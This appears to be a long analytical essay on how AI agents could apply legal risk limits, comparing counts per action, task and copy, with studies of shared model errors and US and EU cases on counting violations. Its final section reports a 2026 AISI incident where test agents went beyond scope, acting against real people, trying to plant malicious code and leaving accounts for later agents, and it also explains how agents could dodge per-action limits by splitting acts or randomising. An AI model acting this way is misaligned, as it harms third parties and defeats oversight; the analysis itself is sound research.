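Copies of a model have the same training, so they probably share many mistakes about the law. For example, a court may issue a ruling after the training data ends. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access, and only one correctly answered a question about a 2024 constitutional ruling. The researchers attributed the failures to the ruling being too recent. Every copy of a model would have the same gap until somebody gave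 it the ruling or a way to look it up.

The closest measurement of the split between shared and independent error comes from numerical estimates, not law. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small models to 529 rough-estimation questions. They divided each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied from answer to answer. The errors in two answers from the same model to the same question correlated at about 0.91. Once the researchers allowed for the common part, the remaining errors were unrelated, as in the model with *q* and *r*.

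If the errors in *n* answers correlate at *ρ*, the answers are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Thirty copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7% in the typical model, whereas it would have reduced it by 74 to 79% without the shared error. When the copies could see each other's answers and revise their own, the answers became more alike but the shared error remained.

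Evidence on legal documents is thinner. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a statement. They put 30 such questions to each model twelve times, in four layouts. GPT-6 Astra gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on six questions, which made up 72 of its 85 wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 did this on only one question, which made up 12 of its 48. When the researchers tested Sonnet on 93 more contracts, persistent mistakes made up 72 of its 171 wrong answers. The share varies a lot between models and samples, but it was still about two-fifths in the larger sample.

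However, copies of a model do not always agree about the law. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models which side should win in 500 US appeals cases that had divided the judges. They put each case to each model 20 times, using the settings that should make answers vary least. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them; the answers differed in the weight they gave to each argument.

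These models are old and the cases are unusually hard, but Claude 3.5 agreed with the court only about 53% of the time, and its answers to the same case varied too little to explain the rest. On more than a third of the cases, all 20 of its answers must have gone against the court. If an agent's test of legality is what a court would decide, as O'Keefe and colleagues prefer, then all 20 answers share the same error in those cases.

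Copies may also differ in whether they notice a legal issue. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two runs of one model on the same 50 judgments produced overlapping but different lists of legal issues, with an agreement score of 78%. An oversight by one copy is therefore less likely to affect every call than a misreading built into the model.

The wording of the instructions can also change a model's judgment. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports a test of 15 models on 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words, with nine versions of each question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, changing the wording changed the judgment at least once. Copies in a single deployment usually have the same instructions, so they may share a reading that copies of the same model in other deployments do not.

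Some mistakes persist when the prompt is reworded. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which 53 people wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each question. On 28% of the graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tried the question, though that was usually only two or three people. Ding also found that the order of the options influenced the answers, so not all of these mistakes reflect a false belief about the subject.

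A shared mistake need not spread to unrelated questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between a model's errors on different questions when it answered each one independently. Links appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. If an agent misreads the consent rule, that would then be little evidence that it also misreads the rule on calling hours, unless something in the deployment's setup affects both.

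None of these studies measured errors as rare as 1 in 10,000. Their benchmarks contain questions that models often get wrong, and rare errors on routine calls could have quite different causes. The studies make independence a poor default assumption, but they do not give a value of *q* for the collection agency. Even if the copies make the same mistakes, it does not follow that they count as one agent.

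### Models from different developers

Using models from several developers probably helps an agency avoid shared errors, but less than it would if the models' answers were independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty answers from thirty models would be worth fewer than two independent answers.

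Manrique and colleagues found a similar pattern on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of the overlap in errors comes from the test itself, because some of the hardest questions were unfair, for example because they depended on a document the models did not have.

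Better models do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they had different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same with newer systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time when they judged which of two responses was better, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

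Predicting a court's decision is a kind of forecasting, and models also tend to err in the same direction when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Human workers can also share an error if their agency trains them all from the same mistaken manual.

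Other measures give lower figures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, using a scale on which 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.17, and those with the least similar averaged 0.09. The scale also counts cases where only one model is wrong, so these figures are not directly comparable with the correlations above. But they suggest that an agency would gain more by choosing models that behave differently than by choosing different suppliers.

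Models also disagree about what the law means. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into logical rules, then searched for cases on which the rules gave different answers. The models split evenly over whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators disagree on this point too.

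Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 requests to run such a system, and courts are equally likely to find it legal or illegal. If the organisation uses one model, which is equally likely to allow or refuse the requests, there is a one in four chance that the model allows them and the courts find the system illegal, making all 1,000 runs illegal. If it divides the requests evenly between a model that allows them and one that refuses, there is a one in two chance of 500 illegal runs. The expected number of illegal runs is 250 either way. Using both models halves the worst outcome but doubles the chance of at least one violation, so a single model would be better under a limit on that chance.

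## How statutes and courts count violations

A limit on the expected number of violations needs a definition of one violation. If the collection agency calls a debtor five times without valid consent, it may have broken the law five times or once, depending on the statute. Some statutes specify how to count violations. Otherwise courts have to decide, usually because someone facing many penalties argues that only one is due.

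In American law, the unit of prosecution is the conduct that makes up one criminal offence. It differs from the unit of aggregation, because a statute could make every call a separate offence while the agency's limit covered a whole year of calls.

### One trip, one decision

In *Bell v. United States* (1955), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the defendant had taken two women across a state line for prostitution on the same trip in the same vehicle. The Mann Act made it a crime to transport "any woman or girl" for that purpose, but did not specify whether transporting two women together was one crime or two. The trial court sentenced him to consecutive terms of two and a half years, one for each woman.

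The Supreme Court held that he had committed one offence. Justice Frankfurter wrote that Congress could have made each woman a separate offence, and that a skilled lawyer could reasonably argue for either reading. He decided the case by the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubt about a criminal statute against the harsher punishment. Three justices dissented, arguing that the Act protected each woman and that Congress surely did not mean to make things easier for someone who transported women "by the bus load".

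It can be hard to decide whether even a single trip is one offence or several. An opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *McCray v. U.S.* (1972) raises the question of whether a man who moves around the country with one woman, in one continuous enterprise, commits a new offence each time he crosses a state line.

In *United States v. Universal C.I.T. Credit Corp.* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court had already adopted a much broader unit for a different statute, the Fair Labor Standards Act. Prosecutors had charged a company and its managers with 32 counts: six for paying less than the minimum wage, twenty for unpaid overtime and six for poor records. The trial judge assumed that the fine could reach $320,000, at $10,000 a count. He dismissed all but three counts, one for each duty, and the Supreme Court agreed. It held that the offence was a course of conduct, which includes every violation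 that arises from a single thought, purpose or action.

In the Court's example, a manager wrongly decides that a certain activity is not work, so the company does not pay for it. That is one offence, no matter how many employees go unpaid or for how many weeks. If the manager also decides to underpay piece workers, that is a second offence, even when both decisions affect the same employee in the same week.

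The Act's legislative history supported this reading. An early bill had made the underpayment of each employee a separate offence with a maximum fine of $500, but Congress dropped that clause and raised the maximum to $10,000. Justice Douglas, dissenting, replied that the Act never mentions a course of conduct and requires employers to pay "each of his employees", which makes the employee the natural unit. Civil claims were already counted by employee, since each one could sue for what the company owed. One pay policy could therefore be a single crime and lead to dozens of civil claims.

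The Court was reading one wage statute, and applying its reasoning to AI agents extends it. Still, the manager's wrong decision closely resembles an error that all copies of an agent share. If the law on debt-collection calls counted offences in the same way, a wrong reading of the consent rule would produce one offence, however many calls relied on it. For the fleet whose 10 million calls all depend on one reading, the expected number of offences would fall from 1,000 to 0.0001. A developer could then also meet a limit on the expected number by making every copy rely on the same opinion.

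Errors that look independent are harder to count this way. If an agent calls a thousand debtors too late because each has moved to another time zone, all the calls may result from somebody's initial decision that the agent should trust area codes, even though they look like separate mistakes. The Court conceded that it may take a trial to find out whether a set of acts is a single course of conduct, so an agent can hardly settle that before each call.

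### Reports or accounts

Civil penalties raise the same problem. US law requires people with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts to report those accounts every year, and the maximum penalty for a violation that is not wilful is $10,000. Alexandru Bittner failed to file proper reports on time for five years. The government treated each account on each report as a separate violation, 272 in total, and assessed $2.72 million. Bittner argued that each report was a single violation, which made the maximum $50,000. The US Supreme Court agreed with him, five to four, in *Bittner v. United States* (2023).

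The majority reasoned that the statute imposes a duty to file reports and that a person either files a proper report or does not, so a report with fifty mistakes is one violation, just like a report with one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against IRS on Foreign Account Reporting Penalties* (2023), the four dissenters thought that the duty arises from each relationship with a foreign bank, such as an account, and that the annual form is only the procedure for reporting those relationships. The majority opinion also cited the rule of lenity, but only one other justice joined that part.

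How much the choice matters depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose an agent prepares a report that covers 54 accounts, as Bittner's did for 2011. It might have a 1% chance of getting each account wrong, independently of the others. Or its only possible error might be overlooking the duty to report, with a 1% chance of doing so.

| Expected number of violations | Counting by report | Counting by account |
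|---|---|---|
| Independent errors in each account | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| One error that affects the whole report | 0.01 | 0.54 |

The two counts nearly agree when errors are independent but differ by a factor of 54 when an error is shared, so the choice between them matters most for mistakes that copies of one model are likely to make together.

Two other features of the case make the legal count hard for a designer to borrow. First, when someone wilfully leaves out an account, the maximum penalty is $100,000 or half the balance in that account, whichever is greater, so the penalty then depends on the individual account. It also depends on a state of mind, and for software that means deciding what a company knows in the eyes of the law. Second, the government said the Treasury could require a separate report for each account, which would restore the larger total. The Court replied that this power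 was not at issue. If the government was right, the number of violations depends partly on how officials design the paperwork.

### Scans or people

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act regulates the collection of fingerprints, face scans and similar data, and lets people sue for up to $5,000 per violation. In *Cothron v. White Castle System* (2023), which concerned a restaurant chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints at work, the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a person has a new claim for every scan or transmission, rather than a single claim. McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update* reports that White Castle estimated this could cost it more than $17 billion if the suit covered up to 9,500 current and former employees.

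The dissent would have counted only the first scan as a violation. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Quick Takes on Illinois Supreme Court Opinions Issued Friday, February 17, 2023* (2023), the majority responded to the size of the potential damages by saying that judges had discretion over them and that the legislature should make its intentions clear.

The legislature did so in an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's data by the same method now commits "a single violation", and that person can recover at most once for it. For 9,500 employees at $5,000 each, the total would be $47.5 million.

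The amendment did not say whether it applied to lawsuits already filed. Three federal district courts held that it did not. On 1 April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed all three. One plaintiff had claimed $7.5 million for about 1,500 fingerprint scans, according to the National Law Review's *One and Done* (2026), and under the amendment he can recover at most $5,000. The Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and its prediction does not bind Illinois's own courts. O'Keefe and colleagues would like agents to judge legality by making this kind of prediction, but in this case experienced judges made it and reached opposite answers.

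The Seventh Circuit's reasoning matters more for agents than the size of the damages. The legislature had amended the section on damages but not the section on what companies may not do. Barnes & Thornburg's *Seventh Circuit Rules BIPA Liability-Limiting Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that the rights and duties under the Act did not change. On this reading, each of the 1,500 scans can still be a breach, even though the last 1,499 add nothing to what the plaintiff can recover.

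The same conduct therefore has two legal counts, one for breaches and one for payments. If an agent's limit counted payments, an agent that had illegally scanned somebody's finger once could keep scanning it every day without using up any more of its allowance. The dissenters in *Bell* had the same worry about the bus load. An agent that reasons this way treats the law as a price list, as O'Keefe and colleagues' AI henchman does, so a law-following agent should count breaches.

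European data-protection law also separates the two counts. Under Article 83(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if an organisation breaks several provisions through "the same or linked processing operations", the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the gravest infringement. Suppose an agent at a European collection agency sends debtors' files to the wrong people, and a regulator finds two infringements. One is weak security, with a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The other is a breach of the basic principles for handling personal data, with a maximum of €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. If the operations are linked, there are still two infringements, but the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the second. The GDPR does not define "linked", so it can be unclear whether a month of misdirected files is one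 set of operations or many.

### Rules that take several acts to break

In all these disputes, each act was illegal on its own, and the courts only had to decide how to group the acts. Other rules forbid a pattern of acts, each of which would be legal by itself.

Regulation F, the US federal rule on debt collection, sets a call limit that applies directly to the calling agent. It presumes that a debt collector has broken the law if it calls a person more than seven times in seven consecutive days about a particular debt. The collector can try to rebut this presumption, and some calls, such as those that fail to connect, do not count. The limit applies to each debt, so an agency collecting two debts from one person could make fourteen calls in a week without triggering the presumption.

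Now suppose the agency runs eight copies of its agent without a shared record of calls, and each copy calls the same debtor once about the same debt in the same week. Each copy is well within the limit, but the agency has made eight calls. Regulation F restricts the debt collector, and the agency is one debt collector however many copies it runs, so the presumption applies even though no copy's conduct would be illegal on its own.

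It is not obvious what risk each copy should assign to its call. Say that every copy has an independent 90% chance of calling the debtor that week, and that the calls come in random order. A copy that is about to call could work out any of three figures:

- If it counts only its own calls, the risk is zero.
- The chance that its call will be the eighth, and so the one that exceeds the limit, is about 6%.
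- The chance that its call will belong to a series of eight is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

With a threshold of 10%, the copy may make the call if its risk is measured by either of the first two figures, but not by the third. The figures also add up differently. Before the week begins, the chance that all eight copies will call is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the expected number of violations is 0.43. Adding up each copy's chance of making the eighth call gives 0.43 as well. Adding up each copy's chance of taking part in a series of eight gives 3.4, although there can be at most one violation. For a rule like this, the formula therefore gives the expected number of violations only if each violation is assigned to the single act that completes it.

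A shared call log makes most of this arithmetic unnecessary. The copy that would have made the eighth call sees seven entries and waits. Its threshold still applies to one call at a time, but it now has better evidence about that call. A rule against a series of calls therefore gives the agency a strong reason to pool information across copies, which is different from pooling their risk. The log also helps with Regulation F's similar presumption against calling within seven days after a telephone conversation with the person about the debt. Two copies can trigger that presumption if one calls the day after the other had such a conversation.

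A log of actions does not always show whether someone broke the law, because that can depend on their purpose. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it is a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report, even if the money was honestly earned. Suppose a shop owner deposits $9,000 in cash on each of three days. This is legal if each deposit is simply what the shop took, but it is a crime if she had $27,000 on the first day and divided it to keep the bank from reporting it.

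If she asks three copies of an agent to arrange one deposit each, each copy may have no evidence of the plan. (A user could split an assignment in the same way to get around a limit applied to one action at a time.) A shared record would reveal a suspicious pattern, but the agents would still have to judge why she chose those amounts. Each agent would then be estimating the risk that its deposit is part of an illegal plan, which it cannot do from that deposit alone.

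### What the legal count leaves open

The law's count could also set the unit for risk. A limit on the risk of faulty foreign-account reports would then apply to each report, and a limit on the risk of illegal fingerprint scans to each scan. Lee-Stronach wanted a level of description that is not ad hoc, and a unit from a legislature or court has more authority than one a developer invents. This choice would also fit the argument for law-following AI, which is based on the idea that public institutions should define an agent's constraints.

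However, courts choose these units to decide how much to punish somebody. In *Bell*, the court counted one offence because doubt about a criminal statute should favour the defendant, a principle called lenity. That is a good reason to spare a man a second prison term, but it doesn't justify letting an agent run a larger risk. An agent that applied lenity to its own risk limit would allow itself more illegal conduct wherever a statute was vague.

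Legal counts also differ from one rule to the next. In one month the calling agent might make three late calls, exceed the seven-call limit on one debt and mishandle a file. Counting each as one violation gives a total of five, but they have little in common. Weighting them by severity would make the total more meaningful, though the designers would have to choose most of the weights, since statutory penalties are only a rough guide to severity.

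More importantly, a definition of one violation, such as the one in *Bittner*, does not determine whose violations to add up or over what period. Suppose an agent at an accounting firm prepares foreign-account reports for 1,000 clients every year, each report has a 0.1% chance of being deficient, and the limit is 0.01 expected violations. Under *Bittner*, each deficient report is one violation. The expected number is 0.001 for one client in one year and 0.005 for one client over five years, both within the limit. For all 1,000 clients in one year, it is 1, a hundred times the limit.

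Regulation F specifies a party (the debt collector), a subject (a particular debt) and a period (seven days), but only to define when the presumption arises. An agency that works on 10,000 debts all year has 52 weeks for each debt, or about 520,000 in total, in which it could make an eighth call. If the chance is one in a million each week, the expected number of breaches is about 0.5 a year for the agency and about 0.00005 for each debt. The regulation does not set an acceptable number of breaches, so it does not specify which of those figures a limit should apply to.

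## Counting per action or per task

The single action is the smallest of the five units and probably the one a designer would try first. The collection agent estimates the risk of its next call, compares that risk with the threshold and ignores every other call. The total risk across calls can then grow very large, but there are good reasons to judge each call separately.

### The argument for the single action

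Nobody seems to have set out the argument for AI agents, but it could go like this:

1. A limit on risk tells an agent when to refuse, and an agent can refuse only what it is about to do.
2. The agent knows most about an action just before it acts.
3. Earlier lawful actions are no reason to forbid this one.
4. So the limit should apply to the next action alone, on the evidence the agent has at that moment.

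An agent can refuse only actions it has not yet taken, but its reason for refusing can include the risk of its earlier actions. A bank, for example, may decline a card payment for a cheap lunch because of everything else the cardholder bought that month. So although a limit takes effect at a single action, it can measure the risk of many actions together.

The point about evidence is stronger, because the agency has only averages when it plans its month, such as the share of debtors who have moved. At 8.40 p.m. the agent can look up this debtor's address and read what she said last time. This mostly helps with doubts about facts. Whether her consent covers an artificial voice is a legal question, and it will be as doubtful on the last call as on the first unless a court rules in between. An agent that looks at one call at a time may also miss that forty debtors complained about late calls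 this week, which would suggest that it works out time zones wrongly.

The claim about earlier lawful actions is the hardest to reject. Suppose the agent has made 100 calls, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk, and a 1% limit covers the whole series. If it knows that all 100 were legal, the only risk left is that of the next call. If it does not know, the chance of at least one violation is already 0.995%, and another call raises it to 1.005%. Refusing keeps the total down by a hundredth of a percentage point, and leaving out the first call would have done the same. Nothing about the 101st call makes it worse than the others. (Earlier calls can make a later one illegal, as under Regulation F, but the agent should then include that in the later call's own risk.)

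Barrington defends a view that supports the opposite conclusion. In one of his cases, a person may accept at most a 5% chance of killing someone, and has to choose between act A, with a 2% chance, and act B, with a 6% chance. Both acts would kill in one possible situation, which has a probability of 2%. If the person leaves that situation out, B's risk falls to about 4%, which is within the limit. Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory, implies that leaving it out should make no difference to the choice, since both acts have the same result there. Barrington thinks anyone with a limit on risk should reject the axiom, because the risk the acts share can put the total over the limit.

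The risk from the first 100 calls is also there whatever the agent does next. But Barrington's shared risk comes from an act the person has not yet chosen, whereas the agent has already made these calls. His reasoning so applies more naturally to a designer choosing one rule for all 101 calls than to an agent deciding whether to make the last one.

### Criminal trials

Courts are the best-known precedent for judging acts one at a time. A jury decides whether the evidence against one defendant meets the standard of proof, regardless of how many other people juries have convicted. Any system that tries enough people will still convict some innocent people. If juries convicted 10,000 defendants who each had a 1% chance of being innocent, about 100 would be innocent.

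Huemer uses trials to argue against absolutism. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. Huemer argues that if her view requires courts to be certain of guilt, they can never punish anyone. If it allows some doubt, the courts as a whole will almost certainly punish some innocent people, and setting up a system that one knows will do that seems just as wrong. Anscombe's view therefore threatens to rule out any meaningful system of criminal justice.

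Huemer also shows that counting earlier verdicts would have odd results. Suppose a jury may run at most a 5% risk of convicting an innocent person. A jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might then have to be 99% sure in its next case, while a new jury could convict at 95%. Two members of the same jury might need different standards because one had served before. If the verdicts of all juries counted together, the standard would approach certainty as the courts heard more cases.

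Someone who favors counting risk per action can use the same example to support their view. Courts apply a limit to each verdict, and few people think a juror should acquit because other juries have made mistakes. So a limit on each case is workable, and the near-certainty of some wrongful convictions is not by itself enough reason to reject it.

Huemer could accept most of that. He prefers a moderate view, on which a possible wrong counts in proportion to its probability and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. On that view, a society may tolerate some wrongful convictions to punish the guilty. He denies only that an absolutist can consistently tolerate them. But the designers of a law-following agent don't have to be absolutists. They might choose a threshold because an auditor can check it, without believing that one illegal call is worse than any loss, however large.

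The reply shows that people can apply a limit case by case and accept the total, but not that they would accept any total. Courts also differ from the calling agent in ways that keep their total down. Each trial takes a courtroom, a judge and weeks of preparation, while the agency can double its calls overnight. Copies of one model also tend to repeat the same mistakes, but new jurors hear each case. When many verdicts do depend on one mistake, such as a faulty laboratory test, it makes sense to reopen them all together.

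Jurors who convict an innocent person after a fair trial have normally broken no law themselves, but a call at 9.40 p.m. is illegal even if the agent had good reason to think it was 8.40, unless the statute excuses honest mistakes. Because the agency is adding up its own violations, it has more reason than a juror to care about the total.

### What counts as one action

A limit on each action also requires a way to count actions, and philosophers disagree about how to count them even for a single movement. In Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), a man flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson, like Anscombe, counted one act with four descriptions. Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), would count four acts, because each has a different property. Huemer sides with Davidson in a brief remark that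 people either perform an action or do not, though the same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another.

The choice of theory could change whether the agent may act. The call discussed earlier had a 4% chance of being too late and a 3% chance of lacking valid consent. If the call is one act, its risk is 6.9%, which exceeds a 5% threshold. A designer who followed Goldman could treat calling too late and calling without consent as separate acts, and each would fall below the threshold. But Goldman also groups the acts that grow out of one movement into a tree, and the designer could apply the threshold to the whole tree. Either theory then gives 6.9%, so a designer can easily solve this part of the problem by combining the risks from every way in which one step could be illegal.

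Neither theory gives a rule for where one step ends and the next begins, and software makes the boundary harder to draw. An agent acts through tool calls, which are instructions to an outside program. It may need only one call to pay a supplier on one system but twenty on another: several to find the account, several to enter the name, amount and invoice number, and one to confirm.

Defining an action as a step with an effect outside the model helps here, because filling in a payment form has little effect until the agent confirms it. Almost all the risk then falls on the last call, and the payment gets the same verdict on both systems. The definition helps less if the agent pays the bill in twenty instalments, because each one moves money. The opposite problem arises when one call submits a file of 500 salaries and the bank makes 500 transfers.

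Tool calls are attractive units because they are easy to check. Lichkovski and colleagues judged whether a call was legal from the values the model entered in it. They acknowledge that their benchmark does not capture interactions over several steps, and suggest that later work check the outcome of a whole series of calls. They also note that more open-ended tools would be closer to real use but would make the results harder to verify.

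### Splitting an action

Suppose the collection agency wants to send 100 debtors' files to a law firm. Each file has an independent 0.2% chance of belonging to someone who has validly objected to such a transfer. If the agent sends all 100 in one message, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, and a limit of 1% per action forbids it. A message with five files has a risk of 0.996%, just under the limit. The limit therefore allows the agent to send the same files in twenty messages of five, even though the total risk is still about 18%.

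If an act with a total risk *P* divides into *m* equally risky, independent steps, each step has a risk of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*m*). This risk falls towards zero as *m* grows, so an agent can meet any per-step limit above zero by splitting the act into enough steps. The case of the two missile commanders is similar, except that Barrington divides up the possible outcomes of one act rather than the act itself.

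Splitting a task into smaller actions does not lower the risk of each action if they all depend on the same uncertain legal question. Suppose the only doubt is an 18% chance that the law bars the agency from sending files to this firm. Every message then carries an 18% risk, even if it contains one file, and a limit below 18% stops all of them. A limit on each action is therefore hardest to evade when one mistake would make every action illegal, and easiest when the errors are independent.

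A developer who trains an agent to finish its tasks under a limit on each action may unintentionally teach it to evade the limit by favouring small steps, since each one stays within it.

A person can also shrink a risk by making the act depend on chance. Barrington imagines someone pointing a gun at a woman, with 99 of its 100 chambers loaded. Pulling the trigger would save many other people if the empty chamber came up, but an absolutist may not pull it. Now suppose the person tosses several coins and pulls the trigger only if they all land heads. With enough coins, the chance of killing her falls below any limit, and fourteen are enough for Barrington's own limit of 1 in 10,000. He admits that his theory permits this and finds it difficult to justify.

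A calling agent could do something similar with a call that has a 50% chance of being illegal, by running a program that places the call only if a random draw from the numbers 1 to 100 comes up 1. Each run has a 0.5% risk, which is within the 1% limit, but running the program once for each of 100 such debtors gives about a 39% chance of at least one illegal call. The limit would stop the call if the program only made the draw and the agent then had to place the call itself, but when the program does both in one step, the limit applies only to the program as a whole.

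### Judging the plan as a whole

The obvious fix is to add up the risk over each task. An agent usually forms a plan when it receives an assignment, and it can refuse the assignment as well as any later step. When it forms the plan, it has not yet taken any of the actions, so the objection about earlier lawful actions does not apply. The agent is choosing the actions together, as Barrington's argument requires.

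Counting by task also avoids having to decide what counts as one action. The plan to send 100 files has an 18% risk whether the agent sends them in one message or twenty, and paying a supplier in full has the same total risk however many tool calls it takes.

A plan's risk depends on how likely the agent is to reach each step. If *rᵢ* is the chance that it reaches step *i*, and *pᵢ* is the risk of that step once reached, the expected number of violations is *r*₁*p*₁ + *r*₂*p*₂ + … + *rₙpₙ*. Suppose the agent plans to call a debtor up to 50 times but will stop when she pays, and each call has a 10% chance of persuading her. It will make about ten calls on average. If each call has a 1 in 10,000 risk of breaking the law, the expected number of violations is about 0.001, compared with 0.005 if the agent were certain to make all 50 calls. A limit of 0.002 would allow the plan with the stopping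 rule and forbid the plan without it.

The drawback is that the agent makes this estimate at the start, before it knows what the debtor will say or whether she has moved. It can use the estimate to rule out a plan that is too risky on average, but it still needs to check her address before the call.

### Endless, divided and interrupted tasks

Some assignments have no end. If an agent is told to collect every debt as it falls due, and each call carries the same independent risk, however small, the agent will almost certainly break the law eventually. The total risk could stay within 1% if it were 0.5% in the first month and the risk added each month were half that of the month before, but legal doubt rarely shrinks like that.

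The agency could treat each month as a separate task. At 100 calls a month, the expected number of violations is 0.01 a month. That might be acceptable, but it adds up to 0.36 over three years. If the agency used weeks instead, the same limit per task would allow about four times as many calls. Choosing a short period is another way of splitting an action. The method is more convincing when the period exists for some other reason, as with a payroll run or a tax return, because the deployer can't easily shorten it.

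A main agent may also split a task among subagents, which are further copies that each do part of the work. Suppose it gives twenty subagents five files each. If each subagent treats its own instructions as the whole task, it will calculate a risk of 0.996% and send its files. To prevent this, a designer can define the task as the original assignment and have the main agent add up its subagents' risks. The main agent will depend on their reports, since only the subagent that opens a file sees the debtor's objection.

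This definition fails when a person splits the job before the agent sees it. Twenty requests to send five files each count as twenty original assignments. Whether they form one task depends on what the person is trying to do, and the agent may have no way to tell.

A harder case is when the agent discovers a risk midway through a task. Suppose it is making 40 salary payments, each with a 0.02% risk of breaking the law. The plan's expected number of violations is 0.008, which is under the limit of 0.01. After 25 payments, the agent learns that one of them had a 5% chance of breaching a court order that froze the money. The total is now above 0.05, and the agent cannot bring it back under the limit.

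If the limit applies to the whole task's risk, re-estimated using the latest evidence, the agent has to stop, even though the remaining 15 payments are as safe as before and the employer probably has a legal duty to make them. The rule might even forbid a message to correct the mistake if the message carried some small risk. If the limit applies only to the remaining steps, the agent can finish, but after every discovery it can again take on risk up to the full limit.

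It might be better to count each step at the risk that a reasonable check would have revealed when the agent took it. If the agent could not have discovered the court order at the time, the first 25 payments used up 0.005, and the other 15 need only 0.003. The agent may finish, but it should also report the suspect payment and try to reverse it. If a simple search would have found the order, the full 5% counts, so the agent gains nothing by not looking. This rule would still need an exception for steps that the law requires.

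### Nineteen actions in ten runs

A test in July 2026 shows how much a count depends on the unit chosen. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, had seven models attempt a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some agents went beyond the scope of the test and took action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. AISI's figures give the following counts and rates.

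| | All seven models | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 122 | 43 | 35 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| Runs with at least one | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Share of runs with at least one | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Unsanctioned actions per run | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Even 10 may be too high a count of separate events. AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that most came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. It also varies its terms, calling the 19 both actions and cases in the summary but "instances" in a passage of the technical report quoted by the blogger Willison (2026).

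AISI counted actions as unsanctioned if they fell outside the scope of its test, whether or not they were illegal, so its figures are not a count of violations of law. GitHub, the software platform that some of the agents used, confirmed that some actions violated its terms of service, but breaking a company's terms is not always illegal. A court might well find that the most serious attempt, to get malicious code into a public project, was illegal. The figures also do not show how often agents take unsanctioned actions in ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards.

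A rate per action could make the same behaviour look negligible. If each run had involved 500 actions (an invented figure), the rate would be 19 out of 61,000, or about 0.03%, which is far below a 1% threshold. But a per-action threshold applies to the agent's evidence about the action it is considering, not to the average across actions, and an agent about to deceive a stranger has plenty of evidence that something is wrong. Such a threshold could have stopped many of these 19 cases if it had covered unsanctioned acts and the agents had applied it honestly.

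The runs were also not fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. Counting by run puts the earlier agent's preparation and the later agents' use of it in separate units.

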